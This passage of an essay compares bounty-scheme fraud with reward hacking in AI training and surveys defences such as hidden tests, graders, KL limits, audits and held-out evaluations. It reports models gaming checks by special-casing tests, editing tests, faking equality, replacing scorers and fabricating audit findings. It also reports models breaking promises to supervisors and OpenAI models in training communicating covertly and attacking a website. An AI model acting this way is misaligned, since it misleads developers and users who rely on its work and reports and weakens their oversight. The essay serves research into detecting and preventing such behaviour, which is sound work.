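The algorithm makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the behaviour in other attempts less likely. Suppose a model tries eight times to write a function that recognises prime numbers. Six attempts fail the tests and earn 0. One works and earns 1. The last just lists the answers that the tests check for, and it also earns 1. Both passing attempts have an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm therefore strengthens the list of answers as much as the working function.

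Cheating can therefore spread even if it starts out rare. Suppose the model works honestly on 95% of its attempts at a hard task and passes 10% of those. It cheats on the other 5% and passes 90% of those. Honest passes make up 9.5% of all attempts and cheating passes 4.5%, so cheating accounts for nearly a third of the successes that training reinforces. If the task were easy enough for honest work to pass 80% of the time, cheating would account for only about 6% of them.

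Training can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. A model that never wrote the list of answers, for example, would never earn a reward for it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* builds on this point.

### Fake passes, copied answers and altered scores

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind published a collection of early cases, including one in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The software steering it had no general knowledge of what people wanted from a race, but recent language models often have knowledge of what the user wants, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests AI systems.

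METR gave o3, an OpenAI model, software and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which that software had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. After o3 came up with one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

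*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises primes, while a test passes only if the function rejects 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set of realistic software repairs, each with a single altered test value. It cheated on 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles altered in the same way.

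The models cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Some wrote functions that counted how often the tests called them and returned different answers on different calls, which can satisfy two tests that contradict each other. Others used special-casing, adding a line that detects the test and returns the answer needed to pass.

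When a model special-cases a test, it writes code that passes the test without doing the job the program is meant to do. This resembles sewing a fake squirrel tail to collect a bounty without killing a squirrel. A county could throw the fake tail away, but somebody may install the faulty program and rely on it.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a closer match to counterfeiting. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for bad behaviour, rewarding it first according to how concerning its findings were and then for identifying a fault they had planted. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Like the men in Portland with their hide noses, it earned its reward by producing false evidence.

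Copying a known answer is more like importing pests from outside the bounty area. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs were known solutions that the model had looked up. These repairs were genuine, as Nevada's coyotes were, but the test was meant to cover repairs that the model worked out itself. The comparison is loose because a copied repair might still help a programmer with a broken program, while a coyote killed in Nevada did much less for a sheep owner in California.

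Some models change the system that produces the score. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. This resembles farming because the claimant takes control of the supply of what the sponsor pays for instead of looking for it. But a rat farmer had to produce real rats, and Hanoi's clerks counted them correctly. Replacing the scoring function is more like breaking into the county office and writing claims in the ledger, which nobody is known to have done in any of the bounty schemes. A closer match for farming would be a model that planted faults in a program to earn rewards for fixing them, but none of these studies reports one.

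AI developers can also reward the wrong thing by mistake. Rogero retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had built an automatic scorer to reward a "Nerdy" personality, and the scorer happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training reinforced those mentions, and OpenAI then used some of the answers to train further models. Pennsylvania's officials made a similar mistake when they paid hawk bounties on cuckoos, and neither error depended on anyone cheating to get the reward.

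### Cheating when honest work is hard

In the hunting model of the previous section, cheating pays better than hunting once animals become scarce. Difficulty seems to have a similar effect on coding models. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, on a set of harder AI research tasks. On one of those tasks it cheated in every run. Difficulty may not be the whole reason, because the model could also read the entire scoring function in the harder tasks.

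Zhong and colleagues found that letting models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%. Their tasks are an extreme case because models could pass them only by cheating, just as hunters could collect a squirrel bounty only by fraud in a county with no squirrels. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate therefore shows what it did when it had no honest way to pass, and is weak evidence of how often it cheats on tasks it can do.

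It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, calls the results mixed. Cursor generally found more cheating in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same tendency, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. A third group tested models on long programming projects and found less cheating in the more capable ones.

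All these figures come from set tests, but Rogero also cites an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions. The models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case of this behaviour.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Rewarding a fake pass may also change how a model behaves on other tasks, whereas a county that paid for a sewn tail lost only $2. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that this happened when they trained a model on the company's own production coding tasks. As the model learned to reward hack, it became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from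 more complex tasks.

Others have found a weaker effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* points out that Anthropic had combined the reward with extra training on synthetic documents. The paper reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to reward hack without becoming egregiously misaligned, meaning that it didn't turn to deception or sabotage on the scale that Anthropic saw. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic study with open models and produced reward hacking consistently but the wider misconduct only inconsistently. The difference in results may be due to the documents, or to the models and tasks.

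There is better agreement that the cheating itself can spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, describes four controlled environments in which models could learn shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence that they were correct or altering a score that the designers had left exposed. In some cases the model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer watching only that score would have seen nothing wrong. Some shortcuts persisted through later training or became harder to remove.

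IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* compares such exploits to general skills. A model that has learned one can find others more quickly, and can pass them on when developers use its output to train another model. A counterfeiter in Portland could also have taught his friends to do it, but a developer can deploy the same model to millions of users.

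### A hunter responds to a price

A bounty hunter already has his own aims, which may be to earn money or to have fewer coyotes near his sheep, and the bounty changes what is worth his while. If the county ends the bounty, he has no reason to go on sewing tails. A trained model, however, can go on cheating after the rewards have stopped. METR points out that o3 cheated on its tasks even though it received no reward for its scores, and takes this as evidence of what earlier training had strengthened.

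If a county raises its bounty from $5 to $10, more people will hunt and perhaps more will cheat, but doubling every reward in GRPO has no effect on training. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other attempts and dividing the difference by the standard deviation. Doubling the rewards doubles both, so the advantages stay the same.

A bounty scheme most resembles training when the mix of people taking part changes. If cheats earn more than honest hunters, honest hunters may give up, and a larger share of claims will be false even though no individual has become less honest. Training similarly shifts a single model towards those of its possible behaviours that earn more reward.

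METR can compare people and models directly, because it pays people to attempt the same tasks and pays them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way o3 did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. But most apparently didn't cheat despite the incentive, perhaps because they thought it was wrong or feared losing the work.

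Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task. It planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the figure at 80%. Asking it to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised the figure to 95%, but with so few runs that increase could easily be chance. Instructions had much more effect on the tasks that Zhong and colleagues used, so the result from this task does not apply generally.

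### Does reward become the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to describe a trained model as wanting reward the way a hunter wants money. The training algorithm uses the reward to determine which behaviour to strengthen, and the model need not represent the reward at all. A model rewarded for fixing programs might learn habits that fix programs or habits that fool tests, and in neither case would it have to care about its score.

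The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Its example is an agent trained to eat pizza that would choose the reward over eating the pizza. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from scored attempts, without the system learning to predict the consequences of its actions and plan with those predictions. GRPO is one of these methods.

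Special-casing a test doesn't refute the essay, because a model can do it from habit, without reasoning about reward. But Turner's definition doesn't require the agent to think about reward either. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 chose to pass the test rather than write a program that followed the instructions on the software repairs, though rarely on the shorter puzzles. That is at least close to leaving the pizza. Whether it meets the definition depends on how reliably a model does the same thing in other situations, and on whether passing a test is the same as reward outside training.

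Critics dispute how widely the argument applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the essayist gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another reply is that a language model has trained on a lot of text about AI training before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may be able to work out what a scorer rewards, and if that reasoning raises its scores, training will strengthen the reasoning along with the answer.

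Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. A well-behaved model and a reward-seeker look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart.

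Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. In the first copy's texts, graders reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's texts, graders reward honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only with a certain tool, which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use.

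They did this with an early and a late version of o3, saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is a better measure than either rate alone. In three of the four cases, the model broke its promise much less often than it had before reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, but that can't explain why the two late copies ended up so far apart.

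They also used trivial choices of coding style, such as which of two kinds of loop to write. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

As a further check, the researchers tested models that others had deliberately trained to reward hack. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the shift grew much less in a second model, based on Kimi K2.5. The people who trained that model thought it had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

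These results weaken the argument that trained models don't pursue reward as a goal, at least for models like o3. They don't show that the late version valued reward for its own sake, because the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour. A model might aim at reward for the whole attempt, or at the credit that training gives to a single action. If both aims lead to the same behaviour, they earn the same reward, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

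### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trick such as special-casing tests works only where there are tests, while reasoning about what the grader rewards works almost anywhere. Suppose that each training step makes a successful strategy 1.5 times as common, and that a model starts by using the local trick in 1% of its attempts and reasoning about the grader in 0.1%. Ten steps in one environment raise these to about 58% and 6%, so the local trick is still ten times as common. If the ten steps are instead spread over ten environments that each need a different trick, each trick is reinforced only once and reaches 1.5%, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced ten times and reaches nearly 6%.

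*Physics of RL* makes this argument with a more careful mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers' tests on several training set-ups support the framework as a description of how traits spread, but they don't establish how common reward-seeking is in any particular commercial model.

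In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the o3 result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, which would fit the theory, but the growth in o3 may instead have come from something particular to that run. Testing more models at several stages of training would help to settle this.

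### Courts, copies and transcripts

Portland's authorities charged the men who faked seal noses, but no court can punish a model. A developer can subtract reward for cheating it detects, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating the detector misses. The law can deter a hunter from ever trying fraud, whereas a penalty in training acts only on cheating the model has already tried.

The developer does have an advantage that no county had, because it can run the same model on the same task again and change one thing at a time. Nobody could have sent the same Hanoi rat-catchers out twice, once paid by the tail and once by the carcass. METR ran o3 20 times with each version of its instructions, and Højmark and colleagues gave opposite beliefs to two copies of one model.

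Developers can also read what a model wrote while working. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on 2,752 past queries to o3 and shared the 15 most suspicious with METR. In those 15, METR could follow the model's reasoning about how to cheat. The evidence for many AI cases is therefore better than the evidence for any rat farm. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

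The records also help only if somebody reads them in time. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to control it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

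## What checks, limits and outcome measurement do in AI training

Bounty sponsors could check claims, limit payments and measure the result. AI developers can do the same, and controlled experiments show how well each method works.

### Hidden tests

A coding model can't easily write a program around tests that it can't see. Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating. When they hid the tests on a set of software repairs, cheating fell almost to zero. But the models also did worse on the original, solvable repairs, probably because failed tests help a model find mistakes in its code.

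Letting models read the tests but not change them restored the scores they earned without cheating. This worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways, such as special-casing. The researchers also tried letting models stop and flag a faulty task for human review. On repair tasks whose tests contradicted each other, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

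Hidden tests can also expose cheating afterwards. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests check them in combination, as a real user would. Every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. Some of that gap may be ordinary error. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

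Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, examined how often hidden tests mislead. For each of 154 hard programming problems, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten. A few honest programs failed a hidden test, which can happen when a program is too slow or misses an unusual case. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test using a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

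An AI judge that read the programs did better. On problems with clear answers, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the 12 known cases. With so few known cases, its true error rate could be much higher.

Hidden tests don't help if the model can find the answer. Many coding tasks come from real repairs to public software. The model gets a copy of the software from just before the repair, and hidden tests check whether it has fixed the fault. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that if the copy contains later history, the model can look up the human programmers' repair. That repair will pass the hidden tests because they were designed around it.

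*Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's account of a training run, lists several leaks of this kind. One set of tasks gave models the names of hidden tests, and another left the finished repair in the software's history. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand but kept finding problems after training began. They eventually made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, which hold the code that sets up the tasks.

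*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports restricting models' network access so that they couldn't download existing fixes. Such measures help, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says they are not enough, because models may find unanticipated shortcuts as they improve.

The bounty record supports this part of the comparison, because inspecting a genuine scalp or a copied repair more closely doesn't show where it came from. But AI developers can cut off a model's internet access, whereas California couldn't close its border to scalps.

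### Rule-based and learned graders

Maths problems usually have definite answers, so a program can use written rules to compare a model's answer with the correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they also rejected about 14% of right answers. For example, a program may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same.

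A learned grader, which is itself an AI model, can recognise correct answers that fixed rules reject. Huang and colleagues kept the rules and used a small learned grader to recheck only the answers the rules rejected. A model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

The researchers then gave the small grader extra training in judging answers. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples but a worse source of reward. After about 450 rounds of training the model, the reward shot up but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not, and it later fell steeply. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

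The fixed examples were ordinary attempts at the problems, so they couldn't show how the grader would perform against a model that exploited the grader's mistakes to earn reward. To test this, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of graders, such as adding a sentence that declared the answer correct. The tricks worked better on graders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict than on graders that give one straight away.

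One of the second kind also held up in a full training run, where its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This is encouraging, but it is only one run. The original small grader also went unexploited in training, even though it accepted a meaningless symbol about 24% of the time when the researchers attacked it directly. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. Like South Dakota's lack of reported fraud, a training run with no visible hacking is weak evidence that the check works.

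### Stricter graders and incomplete checklists

Medical questions often have no single right answer, so developers may give a learned grader a checklist for each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals they examined the checklist items that the grader had newly marked as satisfied, and counted an item as wrongly credited if a panel of three leading AI models unanimously rejected it.

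| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that were wrong, medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, an outside medical evaluation | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 | Reached 0.316 and was still rising at the end |

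On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader was too generous in about 10% of its medical judgments and 20% of its science judgments, compared with about 5% in both for the strong grader. The weak grader therefore started with two to four times as many of these errors, but over the training runs it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each main condition, so the exact ratio could vary, but larger models showed the same rise with the weak medical grader.

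Using a strong grader didn't solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the checklists, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions, but without the checklists it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the marks on the checklists were for including something, and very few were for avoiding errors or irrelevant material.

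Pennsylvania's hawk bounty had the same fault, so the bounty record supports the general point that accurate checking can't correct a badly chosen proxy.

### Auditing a sample

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't find a grader's mistakes by studying the records of a training run if those records contain no information about correctness apart from the grader's own marks.

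If a grader accepts 900 of a model's 1,000 answers, all 900 might be right, or 300 of them might be wrong. Training depends only on the marks, so the rewards, the changes to the model and all its later answers would be the same in both cases. No analysis of the records can therefore tell the two cases apart, and no automatic correction based on those records can guarantee to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing the right ones.

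In an audit, someone checks a sample of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct. Even a small sample can reveal a common error. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no wrong answers is about 0.5%.

Moya and colleagues used audit results to adjust training, pushing the model away from errors the grader had accepted and towards correct answers. The adjustment reversed a fall in one language model's correctness that had occurred while its reward was rising. It works only if it outweighs the reward the model gets for errors. Their proofs also assume that the grader never rejects a right answer, which Huang and colleagues found is often untrue of rule-based graders.

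The history of bounty programmes supports auditing. Alaska's sponsors could not tell from their accounts that they were paying for young salmon, so somebody had to examine the tails to find out.

Developers can also use a monitor to check for cheating and reward the model for passing, but this training can make the monitor less effective, as toy experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrate.

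The bounty record is a misleading guide to how much harm verification errors do in AI training. If a county clerk wrongly accepts one tail in twenty, the county loses about a twentieth of its bounty money, and most claimants may never learn what the clerk missed. In training, a model makes a mistake more often when the grader rewards it. The weak grader in the medical experiment shows how quickly this can happen.

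### Limiting how far the model moves

A developer can also limit how much training changes a model. One method, early stopping, is to end training before the model starts to get worse, or to go back to a version saved before it did. Another is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point.

The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each answer, take the probability that the trained model gives it, divide by the probability that the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the trained model gives:

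KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P is the trained model's probability for answer x and Q is the starting model's. If the two models behave identically, the KL divergence is zero. If the starting model chose between two answers equally often and the trained model chooses the first 90% of the time, it is about 0.37.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models are learned graders trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences and used those as proxies.

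The simplest way to use such a proxy is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the proxy's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. True quality rises too at first, but eventually it falls, because more and more of the winning answers have high scores only through the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows the curve

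R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The number a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The peak is always at d = a/(2b), which is 5 here. At d = 10 the selected answers are no better than the model's ordinary ones, and beyond that they are worse. These values of a and b make the arithmetic easy but don't describe a real system. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tried 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, so the larger experiment tested it beyond the range they had used to choose it.

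Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true quality fell less steeply. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement. A KL limit chosen for one method may therefore not suit another.

A KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the model was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. They also warned against extrapolating the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, since their own models could not.

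### How far is safe

Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods produce similar curves, which the reinforcement learning formula also fits. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

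√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. To double the safe K, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality for their smallest reward model, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the practical finding that the safe distance grows very slowly with more data. They tested both selection among existing answers and an idealised version of training, so actual training runs might behave differently.

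### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that the grader overrates by 1,000 points. It has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing one that the grader overrates by a million. A trained model could raise its average reward by 10 points in either of these ways:

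- It gives the first answer 1% of the time, which produces a KL divergence of about 0.08.
- It gives the second answer once in every 100,000 attempts, which produces a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

The second way gives the same reward with a tiny fraction of the penalty. As the errors get larger and rarer, the penalty shrinks towards zero. The model's average reward can rise without limit while nearly all its answers stay the same as before, so its true quality hardly changes.

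This proves that such models exist, but training might not find them. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also looked light-tailed on the whole, which suggests that the problem didn't apply to them. Limiting the size of the reward prevents this kind of failure. For example, a reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing can't contain a million-point error, although a model can still earn the 1 by cheating.

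KL penalties also slow training down, and some recent developers have dropped them for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann and colleagues propose steering training away from points where a small change to the model would change the reward sharply, because exploits often seem to occur there. This did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including one in which a small model had learned to fool an AI judge of maths answers. But their method could miss an exploit that works just as well after small changes to the model.

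A KL penalty can even preserve mistakes. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was reducing the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A stronger penalty removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of right and wrong answers. The penalty helps only if that original mix is better than the one training would produce.

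### Knowing when to stop

A developer can't tell from the reward when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with weak graders, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked.

They found a cheaper signal than a panel. They showed the model a checklist, let it answer, and then calculated how likely it would have been to give the same answer without the checklist. As long as this likelihood was rising, the model was still learning to follow the checklists. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. This signal can't reveal faults in the checklists, because it measures only whether the model has absorbed them.

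Frequent checks matter if a developer plans to stop early. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that ends training when separate evaluations show quality is falling. On a generated set of training jobs, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1% because most of the training was over before the system detected a problem. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking produced a better model than a KL penalty did. However, GPT-4 was the judge, and the test used only one model, Llama 2 7B.

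These limits can do more in AI training than they did in bounty programmes. A spending cap like the one in Texas limits losses but doesn't improve what the money buys. In AI training, the early gains are often real and the later ones increasingly come from the grader's mistakes, so stopping at the right time can produce a better model than further training would, as well as saving money. The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model, whereas Texas couldn't recover the money it had already spent.

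Without an independent measurement of the result, nobody can tell whether a spending cap like South Dakota's is set correctly, and AI developers have the same problem with a KL limit or a stopping point.

### Why no proxy is completely safe

Developers wouldn't need to measure the outcome if they could find a proxy that always moved in the same direction as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show how hard it is to find one.

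A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic, also at 1, is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always makes a definite choice about each room, this proxy is unhackable. It gives the same reward to some combinations that the owner ranks differently, but it never gives a higher reward to a combination that the owner thinks is worse.

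The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 90% of days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, 0.9 against 0, but is worth less to the owner, 0.9 against 1.

This is why only trivial proxies are unhackable when every possible behaviour is available. If the list of behaviours is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Language models choose their words by probability, so the first case describes them better.

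Some proxies may still work in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the baseline definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict.

Bounties only illustrate the theorem, which doesn't depend on historical evidence. Even with a whole sealskin as proof, the best Massachusetts ever required, a hunter would have earned more for killing ten seals far from any fishing boat than for killing one that was emptying nets. A list of failed bounties wouldn't show how often AI proxies fail.

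### Keeping an evaluation out of training

Developers measure the outcome mainly with held-out evaluations, which are questions or tasks not used in training. These evaluations revealed the problem in several of the experiments described above. In one, the model with the weak grader was getting worse on HealthBench while its reward was still going up.

An evaluation loses its value if the model trains on it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of language models on text containing different numbers of copies of a well-known maths test. Models that had seen more copies scored higher, with a sharp improvement at around 100 copies. Larger models benefited more, and additional training on fresh text reduced the advantage. A model that scores higher because it saw the test may be no better at maths, and the score alone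 doesn't reveal this.

A test can be contaminated without containing exact copies of training examples. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes test questions that closely resemble training examples, and test and training examples that come from the same source. Developers can also leak information by repeatedly consulting the same evaluation when they make decisions.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will differ by luck, and the best will typically be about 62 or 63%. Keeping the version with the best score is best-of-n selection with the evaluation as the proxy. If the developer reports that score, it will overstate the version's ability by about 12 points, even though no version was trained on the test questions.

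Early stopping creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer who uses an evaluation to choose when to stop training needs a different evaluation to judge the result. Keeping the first one private doesn't remove that need, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that a private test removes only one cause of inflated scores.

An independent evaluation can also share the faults of the training reward. At the end of training with the strong grader, HealthBench scores were still rising, but the panel, which judged without checklists, preferred the original model. HealthBench was independent of the training data and the grader, but it also uses checklists, and about 76% of its marks are for including something, so it too favours answers that mention a lot of things. Louisiana's survey has a similar weakness, because damaged marsh drops out of the total when it turns into open water.

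The record of bounty programmes supports keeping measurement separate from payment, as the Columbia River scheme does with its tagged fish. A held-out evaluation protects a developer in the same way, as long as the reward has no connection to it.

But bounty programmes are a misleading guide to how long a good measure lasts. Louisiana can survey its marshes from the air along the same 155 lines every spring because the nutria don't learn where the observers will look. An AI evaluation becomes less reliable as its questions spread into training data and developers use its scores to make decisions, so developers have to keep replacing it.
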